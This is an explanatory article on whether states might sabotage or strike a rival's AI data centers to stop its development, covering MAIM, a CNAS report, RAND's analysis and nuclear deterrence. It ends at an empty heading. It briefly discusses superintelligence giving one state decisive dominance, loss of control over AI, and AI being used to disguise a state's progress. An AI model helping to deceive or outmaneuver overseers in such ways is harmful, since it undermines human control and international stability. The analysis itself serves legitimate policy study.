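# Using force to stop a rival's AI development, and how its risks compare with the race

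## What a forced halt is and who has proposed one

A forced halt occurs when one state uses attack, sabotage or coercive threats to stop or delay another state's artificial intelligence (AI) development without that state's free consent. Methods range from malicious code that quietly spoils a rival's work to a missile strike on a data center. For years the idea appeared mostly in books, essays and online arguments. In 2025 and 2026, people who advise governments began discussing it in their papers, nearly always with the United States and China in mind.

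### The race and its prize

Companies in both countries are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and both governments treat the result as a matter of national power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, roughly 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion.

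Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them, and it could follow AGI quickly. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argued in March 2025 that machines able to do AI research as well as people could speed up the building of their successors, so whoever had them first would keep pulling ahead. In the extreme case, the leader would gain what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist militarily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring such a lead and argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the series *Situational Awareness*, that the survival of the free world depends on who gets it.

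*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives nuclear weapons as a reason to doubt the premise, because even an early superintelligence might be unable to disable a rival's arsenal before the rival noticed and acted. The race also endangers those taking part. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that haste drives developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. A forced halt can therefore appeal both to people who fear a rival's victory and to people who fear an AI that nobody controls.

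### Why compute is the target

Developing AI takes skilled people, ideas, data and compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, describes amassing compute as the present path to breakthrough AI. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, often for months, while the software adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. They then need more chips to run the finished model for its users.

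Bombing a data center would not destroy copies of its models held elsewhere, or the ideas used to build them. Training produces a file that can be copied, and some companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Competitors copy other companies' models by distillation, which means putting questions to a model in bulk and training another model on the answers. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) presents unauthorized distillation of American models as one way that Chinese developers make up for a shortage of chips. Spies may also steal the file itself. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a study that found the new American data centers vulnerable to such theft. Ideas spread even more easily, through published papers and engineers who change jobs.

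AI hardware can't be sent electronically, and the chips come from very few places. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that Taiwan does most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips, and that American companies depend on it too. Data centers are becoming concentrated in a small number of very large sites. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a future in which much economic activity depends on a few dozen "megacampuses", and advises defense planners to think about sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes against them. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, Balents (2026) recounts a precedent for such strikes, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026.

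Most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, so attacking them means attacking the territory of a nuclear power. A single strike would also not be enough. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* dismisses the idea that one drone strike could end a national program, and examines how much infrastructure an attacker would have to destroy and how much delay this would cause. Delay is the right measure because a state that loses its chips but keeps its researchers, designs and backup copies can start to rebuild.

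### Preventive or preemptive, deterrence or compellence

A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to strike, and preventively when no attack is imminent but it wants to stop a danger that may arise later. For example, hitting a stranger who has drawn back a fist is preemptive, while hitting a neighbor who has taken up boxing, because they might win a fight next year, is preventive.

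A country that trains a powerful model has not attacked anyone by doing so, so a strike on its data centers would almost always be preventive. International lawyers find preventive strikes much harder to defend than preemptive ones, but writers on AI often fail to distinguish the two. The TIME essay, for instance, uses the phrase "preemptive sabotage" for action against a state that is only seeking AI supremacy.

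Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep someone from starting an action, as when a sign in a private parking lot warns of towing. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is the use of a threat or limited force to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. A wheel clamp that stays on until the driver pays is an example. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit deterrence with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, because each could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike if it attacked.

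AI development fits that model awkwardly, since both countries are already well into it. A state can still try to deter the next step by announcing a red line, an action that it says or implies will trigger its response. If it demands that a running project shut down, it has moved to compellence, and the other government would have to give up something it already has, probably in public.

The mildest options are diplomacy and economic pressure. The next is denying the rival advanced chips and the machines that make them, which is a borderline case of a forced halt because it slows the rival without damaging anything. Cyberattacks on the rival's systems are more severe, followed by covert physical sabotage by agents or insiders. The most severe option is a kinetic strike, meaning physical destruction by missiles, bombs or drones. A state can also threaten any of these steps and hope never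 to take it.

### How the idea entered policy debate

Many of the strategic terms in this debate come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom examined how an AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. He also noted that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it could have tried to keep its monopoly by threatening to attack the industry behind any Soviet bomb.

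Airstrikes entered public debate in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, called in *Time* for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He opposed the technology no matter who built it, and said that states should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, focused on rivalry between states. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They described a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state holds back because its rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

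*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed answer to the instability that the race could cause, and compares it with an older pattern in which great powers sometimes launched preventive wars when faced with a threatening shift in power. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* welcomed the MAIM paper's candor about missile attacks on data centers, which it treats as something leaders might contemplate if milder measures fail. The same commenter objected that the paper kept describing as inevitable the things it also recommended. The objection is fair, because governments that expect sabotage will prepare for it, and their preparations may make the forecast come true. In December 2025, a commentary in The Dispatch (2025) treated military preemption as one end of the existing range of AGI policies,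 with a government "Manhattan Project" to build AGI at the other.

### The CNAS report of August 2026

The proposal that caused an international row came from CNAS, a mainstream think tank, which published *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27, 2026. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the paper, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program and a former national security staffer in the Obama administration.

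Most of Stokes's analysis has little to do with bombing. He assumes, without forecasting, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would change competition between the United States and China. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. He also denies that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate. It would have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, through channels such as faster growth or new military capabilities, and could sometimes fail. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both states pursuing AGI, one on the verge of it, one in possession, and both in possession. He warns that the phases may blur, because the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor observable. This is a problem for a theory of intervention, because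 an attack meant to stop China just short of AGI presupposes that someone in Washington can tell when China is that close.

None of the nine recommendations is to carry out a strike, but the fifth is to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how the US government might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The sixth is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The others are more familiar and include keeping American technology out of Chinese AI development, tracking the inputs to AGI, and opening diplomatic channels with both allies and China.

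Stokes goes further, discussing what a "laggard state" might do about a leader. It could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He reasons that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation because states already treat them to some extent as normal conduct below the threshold of war, a point reported by the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg in *Съветник на Обама*. The last option is kinetic attack, which he says "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk", in a passage quoted by TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He observes that conventional munitions can destroy data centers, and that bombing them would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. The terms "laggard" and "leader" are general, so they describe Beijing's choices equally well when the United States is ahead,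 as it currently is.

At an online event on September 3, Stokes added that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action. His remarks were reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) that drew on the *South China Morning Post*. According to the article, he also considered preventive strikes before China reaches AGI, and he wanted to plan while the United States leads by some months because China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through robotics.

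Headlines mentioned the bombing but not the exercise it was part of. TechRadar's headline began with the command "Bomb Chinese data centers". *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) was closer to the text. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in an international database of AI incidents, presented an option under study as a proposal and reported wide criticism of "the recommendation". TechRadar, Wilkins and Dir.bg all said that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, which mistakes a stipulation for a prediction.

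Stokes did write about bombing, and he asked officials to work out what would justify it. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese account, separated the parts of his argument more clearly than most coverage. It listed the recommendations first, treated the strike as the most sensitive of several means, and included Stokes's concession that such means could drag the two countries into full-scale war. It also noted that Washington and Beijing were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

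Critics can accept the accurate version and still object. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centers because of how China might or might not use them later would be extremely reckless and would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. This is the standard objection to preventive attack, and calling the plan an exercise does not answer it. However, an exercise could lead officials to the same conclusion as Hartung.

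### The Chinese reply

Global Times, a state-run newspaper in Beijing, responded with an editorial that called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. The editorial emphasized the think tank's closeness to power. Kurt Campbell, one of the think tank's founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and the newspaper suggested that extreme ideas could enter official policy through the same revolving door. It argued that the global digital order will collapse if a government may label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It called for open international cooperation on AI and promised that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed.

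The editorial is careless in places. It says the report raises the possibility of a "preemptive" strike, while Guancha (观察者网) describes a preventive one. That wording weakens the editorial's own complaint, because a preemptive strike is easier to excuse than a preventive one. The editorial also treats Stokes's remark about working backward from the science to the policy implications as an admission of political purpose, but Stokes was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, whose physics earlier policymakers had to learn before they could plan. Guancha's article is just as hostile. It concedes that a think-tank report is not a US government decision but insists that open discussion of this kind poisons the atmosphere.

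The harshest answer came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times* who now speaks only for himself. On the evening of September 4, he wrote on the social network Weibo that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *胡錫進：美國若敢做這件事 中國應打擊美國本土目標*. He argued that China should first hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and then targets in the United States itself, if necessary with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use by 2030, and Hu wanted China to reach that number sooner. He said that he did not want a war, and that a firmer attitude and fuller preparations by China would make one less likely.

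## Why a state might attack rather than fall behind

The preparations that Hu Xijin recommends would make attacking China more damaging for the attacker. Leaders may still attack if they expect waiting to be worse. Political scientists explain many preventive attacks as a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a state that will be stronger later cannot guarantee now that it will keep its side.

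The political scientist James Fearon gave the classic account in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War". War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that can foresee its likely result should be able to divide what they disagree over accordingly and avoid the destruction. Fearon asked why they sometimes fight instead. They may misjudge each other's strength, or lie about their own. They may also fight despite understanding each other perfectly, if power is about to shift between them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Robert Powell's 2006 work as the standard example of such a shift, in which bargaining fails even though neither side lacks information.

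### A promise the stronger state would not keep

The logic can be shown in a model where two states divide a prize worth 1, such as territory, trade or influence, in each of two periods. One state is declining. If it goes to war in the first period, it wins with probability p1, and the winner takes the prize in both periods. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to p2. Fighting in either period reduces its payoff by c.

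War now is therefore worth 2p1 − c to the declining state. To keep the peace, its rival can offer at most all of today's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rival will be stronger and will hand over only enough to make a war not worth starting. That amount is p2 − c, or nothing if c is larger than p2, so peace is worth at most 1 plus that amount to the declining state.

The table gives three cases for a declining state that would win a war today with probability 0.6.

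| Chance of winning later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.05 | Attack |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 | Peace |

Even in the case that ends in an attack, a deal would leave both states better off. The rival could give up the whole prize today and 0.16 of it tomorrow. The declining state would then receive 1.16, slightly more than it would get from war, and the rival would keep 0.84, when fighting would bring it 0.8 minus its own costs. But by tomorrow the declining state's threat to fight will be worth only 0.05, and the rival will have no reason to give up more than that. The declining state attacks because it can foresee this.

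The declining state does not attack if the losses from war are large enough or its decline is mild enough. In general, it attacks only if c and p2 are both smaller than 2p1 − 1, which is 0.2 in these examples. In this model, a state with no better than an even chance of winning today never attacks, however steep its decline.

That last result depends on the future being short. Suppose the states divide the prize ten times, and the declining state has a 0.3 chance of winning a war before the first division and no chance afterward. War now is worth 3 − c to that state and peace is worth at most 1, so it gains by attacking if the cost c is below 2. If a loss of power is permanent, a weak state may therefore gain by attacking even when it will probably lose.

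A country leading in AI that wanted to reassure its rivals would face a severe form of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use an overwhelming lead to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival. A public promise works if breaking it would seriously hurt whoever made it, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. A financial penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and power may change the people who hold it.

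They find that a US promise of restraint is hardest to make credible when rivals are certain that the United States will gain powerful AI alone. It is easier if rivals doubt that such a lead is possible, or if they expect it to be temporary, because the promise then has to last only until the rivals catch up.

### When losing the race means losing the state

In the model so far, the worst outcome for a state that stays at peace is that it gets nothing later. Leaders may fear that a rival with superintelligence would go much further, such as by overthrowing their government or occupying their country.

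Suppose a state's leaders count losing the state as a loss of 5 and expect to lose it if they lose a war. Suppose also that fighting brings a loss of 2 whether they win or not, and that the prize is worth 2 over both periods. If they attack with a 0.6 chance of winning, they expect to gain 1.2 from the prize, lose 2 from the fighting, and lose another 2 from the 0.4 chance of losing the state, for a total of −2.8. If they wait, they get 1 today and then lose 5 for certain, for a total of −4. They therefore attack, even though the loss from fighting equals the value of the whole prize.

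The result depends on how sure the leaders are about the rival's intentions. If they put the probability that the rival would destroy their state at 0.5, waiting is worth −1.5 and they hold back. At 0.76, attacking and waiting are worth the same. These values are invented, but they show why the prospect of a ruinous war between nuclear powers is not enough to rule out an attack. Leaders who are convinced that they face ruin anyway will compare the war with the ruin they expect from waiting.

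In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace.

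Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a program, and a government seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. However, each advance in AI makes superintelligence harder to dismiss, so disbelief is unreliable protection against an attack.

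### What raises and lowers the pressure

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, is the most systematic treatment of when AGI might lead to a preventive attack. A later version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the paper's four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

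The pressure to attack depends partly on how leaders expect the balance of power to shift. It is highest if they believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. The pressure falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies have, because a state that is behind can then expect time to catch up. In the two-period model, the expected shift is represented by the gap between p1 and p2 and the number of periods the gap lasts.

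Leaders must also believe that force would work. A rival whose progress depends on a few vulnerable data centers is more tempting to attack than one with many dispersed and hardened sites, so RAND recommends redundancy. This advice applies if AGI requires enormous amounts of computing. If better ideas matter more than the amount of computing, destroying data centers achieves less anyway.

An attack risks damage to the attacker's own country and a general war, so leaders who think they can keep the fighting limited will feel more pressure to act. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that poor odds of success do little to discourage an attack that costs almost nothing, and some ways of attacking AI programs require very small investments. A government unwilling to bomb a data center might still try to corrupt its software.

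The remaining variable is whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable. RAND includes here the expectation that the rival, once stronger, will make excessive demands backed by threats. A state that expects to fight eventually would rather do so before it weakens, but it has much less reason to take the risk if it expects to become poorer and less influential but otherwise be left alone. Reassurance from the rival would therefore reduce the incentive to attack, if the rival could make it believable.

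Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version reaches the same conclusion. No state has yet fought over AGI, so "low" is a judgment rather than a measured frequency, and other writers disagree. Patell and Guest place the RAND work at the low end of the range of opinion and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who advocate MAIM, at the high end.

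All four variables depend on what leaders believe, which creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Clark observes that officials who understand how powerful AI may become are also more likely to consider attacking a rival over it. Keeping officials ignorant is not a good solution, though Clark admits that the case for informing them is not conclusive.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a game that gives a small indication of how beliefs might shape policy. In the game, American intelligence agencies reported that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support. The players mostly wanted to find out what was really happening at home and abroad, and to build up the government's ability to do so. Those who saw an advantage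 in being first favored a more aggressive response.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the reasons given for such a race are in fact reasons against it.

Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both must also expect China to see an American project as a threat to its existence, which could make attacking the project a rational response. The argument for racing therefore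 also gives each side a reason to attack if the other is winning. They call such an attack "preemptive", though the usual term would be "preventive".

They consider three ways a racing state could avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realize how much superintelligence matters, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The state might hide its progress, but a project of this size would leave traces in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win. That would require a race too close to leave the safety margin that some advocates hope to gain from a lead.

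If foreign spies can steal the project's research, they can erase its lead. But security good enough to stop them also removes a peaceful way for rivals to keep up, which gives those rivals more reason to use force. The tightest security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

A rival would still have to fear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that it might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, expecting Washington to limit its response because it would be equally anxious to avoid a nuclear war. They also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game do not risk their own cities, so the result is better evidence of how tempting the option looks than of how often a real government would take it.

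The argument succeeds against anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would bring total dominance, and who expects China not to intervene. It does not establish that China would attack. The two assumptions imply a very large shift in power, which is only one of RAND's variables, but not that an attacker could destroy enough to matter or that the war would stay small. A government that doubted either point could rationally choose to steal the technology or speed up its own program. A country may also want to lead in AI for ordinary economic reasons, without expecting a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and criticize only a race for superintelligence.

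The paper itself concludes that both countries should hold back. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better by racing only if its rival races, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better by racing whatever its rival did. However, the game lets countries only race or hold back, not attack. A state that distrusts its rival can only join the race, even though the paper lists war between great powers as one of the three main dangers of racing, along with losing control of the AI and concentrating power at home.

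### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

China and Russia can already destroy American cities, and the United States can destroy theirs. As long as that remains true, each of them should be able to survive falling behind in AI, which removes the strongest motive for attack. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

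Fearon doubts that AI could protect a state from nuclear retaliation. In an essay for the Perry World House collection, he argues that an AI-enabled state would need either to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or to stop nearly all of them afterward.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could test in advance. Fearon cannot see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, and Fearon cites work by Edward Geist of RAND suggesting that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, they could move to large inland lakes, such as Lake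 Baikal in Russia. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

A perfect defense faces even greater obstacles. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defenders. A state could also bypass missile defenses by smuggling small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities or leaving nuclear weapons on the seabed near its ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

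Fearon's favorite example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with those of its enemies. The United States has thousands more warheads but cannot safely invade, and Fearon expects that this would remain true even if AI made the United States many times richer. A conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if the other has a better army.

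People who disagree suggest ways around these obstacles. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defense that lets nothing through. They also argue that humans asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, so their failure to think of a method is poor evidence that none exists.

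Fearon thinks this way of arguing makes policy impossible to discuss. If AI might do anything that physics permits, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere, by force if necessary. He intends this as a reason to reject the premise, but Yudkowsky, who has called for bombing data centers that break a ban, comes close to accepting the conclusion. Fearon makes one exception. He concedes that an AI that could control the minds of leaders and generals would defeat deterrence and nearly everything else.

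His case is strongest against a sudden disarming strike. A superintelligence might design new sensors and interceptors overnight, but factories would still have to build them and armed forces would have to learn to use them. A frightened rival could use that time to disperse its weapons. His case is weaker over many years, if one country's industry grows far faster than the other's and countermeasures fall behind. An attacker also does not need to prevent all retaliation. Patell and Guest argue that the expected harm from it only has to fall below an unacceptable level. But if losing a single large city is unacceptable, as Katzke and Futerman assume for the United States, the attacker would have to prevent nearly all retaliation. A nuclear deterrent would probably survive the arrival of superintelligence, at least for some years.

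Leaders might not believe that. Mueller argues that what they expect from AI matters more for stability than what it actually does, and a false fear of losing the deterrent could drive them to attack as easily as a justified one. A state that expects a rival's breakthrough to make its arsenal useless can still rely on the arsenal to discourage massive retaliation until then, so it may feel it has to attack before the breakthrough or not at all.

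A frightened state could take dangerous steps short of attacking. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, expects countries to adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Several of the countermeasures that reassure Fearon are high-risk. Unauthorized people could get hold of nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities, and a missile that needs no contact after launch cannot be called back.

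### Who has the motive

Given RAND's verdict, the first case to consider is a leader that already has AGI. It would have a monopoly to lose, and it would attack from a position of strength, which makes war attractive in the two-period model. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s, and an AI leader today would risk much greater losses because its rival already has nuclear weapons. It could also use its AGI to stay ahead peacefully. It would have a strong motive to attack only if it believed that the rival's AGI would be intolerable even when matched by its own.

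The runner-up has more at stake. On current form this means China, although Stokes, in a paper for CNAS, prepares for the possibility that it will be the United States. IAPS examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. IAPS emphasizes that this result would depend on the size of the gap, not on who crossed a particular finishing line first. A China whose AI remained almost as good as America's would have little to fear from coming second.

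This gives Beijing a good reason to stay close behind instead of attacking. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and expecting to put the technology to better use. It would then want to spy on American laboratories, and an attack would cut off the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. But Patell and Guest report that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders think the same way, a breakthrough by an American company could alarm them even if the US government had no plans to use it.

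Taiwan complicates the calculation because it has chip plants and China claims it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there turns into war. Leaders in such a crisis may not calculate as coolly as they do in the model. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the blog Strange Cities, suggests that national pride, or the fear of looking unpatriotic, could make them reject a deal that required giving up any sovereignty. They may also misjudge how far ahead the rival is.

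Russia is a nuclear power with little advanced AI of its own. Katzke and Futerman name Russia and China as states that could regard an American superintelligence as a threat to their existence. Russia's standing as a great power depends heavily on its nuclear weapons, so it has more to lose than most countries if AI makes those weapons obsolete. It is also unlikely to win the race, so it has less reason than China to wait before attacking.

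But Russia would gain little from attacking just one of the leaders. If it crippled American data centers, Chinese development would continue, and Russia would have made an enemy of the United States without escaping the danger. Attacking both would be far riskier. Protecting its deterrent is cheaper, and Poseidon suggests that Moscow already thinks this way. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states losing ground may also be tempted to automate decisions about nuclear launches, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Russia is more likely to respond in these ways than to bomb a data center, though an automated launch system could start a nuclear war by mistake.

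## Knowing when a rival is close enough to justify an attack

A government that feared a rival's AI would have to decide when the danger was close enough to justify an attack. It would need to know how capable the rival's unreleased models were, whether they were already speeding up work on their successors, where that work took place, and how soon it would be too late to attack.

Published forecasts are little help in timing an attack. In the Perry World House collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Their different definitions explain part of the gap, but a government deciding when to attack could face the same disagreement among its own advisers.

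### What outsiders can see

Large data centers are hard to hide because their chips need huge amounts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how the research group combines satellite images with permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity, with margins of error it calls surprisingly narrow. Free, low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that sharper images let analysts count the cooling units, and sometimes the fans on each unit. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much power the chips can draw.

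Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry for a Google site in Nebraska updated in September 2026, shows how much this method can reveal. It estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and as much computing capacity as 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It puts the cost at $9 billion, names four types of Google chip that are probably inside, and projects that capacity will more than quadruple by the third quarter of 2028. It lists the user as Google DeepMind, but labels this "speculative".

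An attacker would want to know who uses a data center. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much, because AI companies rent computing power, sometimes under secret arrangements. Analysts are also more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could provide a significant amount of computing. A data center used to train a new model may look the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions.

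The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications and recommends satellite images as an independent check. An analyst studying China would probably have fewer public documents to compare with the images.

Chip purchases give a rough idea of how much computing power a country could devote to AI. Published models are more direct evidence of what its developers can do. American analysts can download and test many Chinese models, but the tests show only what the companies had achieved by the time of release.

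Governments have to rely on spies for much of their information about a rival's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold judges that China can spy on American AI development more easily than the United States can spy on China's. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, often with poor security. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate because they work closely with a government that faces few restrictions on domestic surveillance.

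Spying also risks escalation. A government with enough access to check whether a rival is close to superintelligence may also be able to steal the research and get there first. A state that discovered a spy in one of its laboratories could not easily tell whether the spy was there to monitor the research or to steal it.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that a standoff based on threats of sabotage can be stable only if countries can see a lot of each other's AI work. They think countries probably can at present, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. The standoff also requires security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but lets rival governments in.

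### What stays hidden

Satellite images can't show a better training method. Arnold therefore wants intelligence agencies to follow new algorithms, model designs and more data-efficient ways of learning as closely as they follow chips and buildings. His main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek developed the model with much less infrastructure than American companies were using, and credited better algorithms for part of its success. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Everyone soon knew about the model because DeepSeek published it, but a government might have no warning of a similar advance that a company kept secret.

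Developers cannot fully predict their own results either. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives the example of how well the next model will find weaknesses in software. Further training or better tools can also make a finished model much more capable. Any internal forecasts that spies stole from a company would include the company's own errors.

A rival might also be developing AGI at a secret site. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge military complex in Beijing might conceal a data center campus for developing AGI. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government running a secret program would try to hide it. This is true, but it means that finding no evidence could never clear the site of suspicion.

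Rivals can also lie. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to make its progress look slower than it is, perhaps using AI to help design the deception. If the state watching it knew this, even accurate signs of slow progress would no longer reassure it.

Kreps sees this uncertainty as the main danger. Governments can count missiles, but much AI progress is in data, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders find hard to assess. She argues that the riskiest time is the ambiguous period before AGI, and that faster development could be safer if it shortened that period. But her argument depends on governments being able to observe test results, the scale of training runs or other signs of progress. Without such openness, faster development would just give intelligence agencies less time to understand what was happening.

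### Two ways to be wrong

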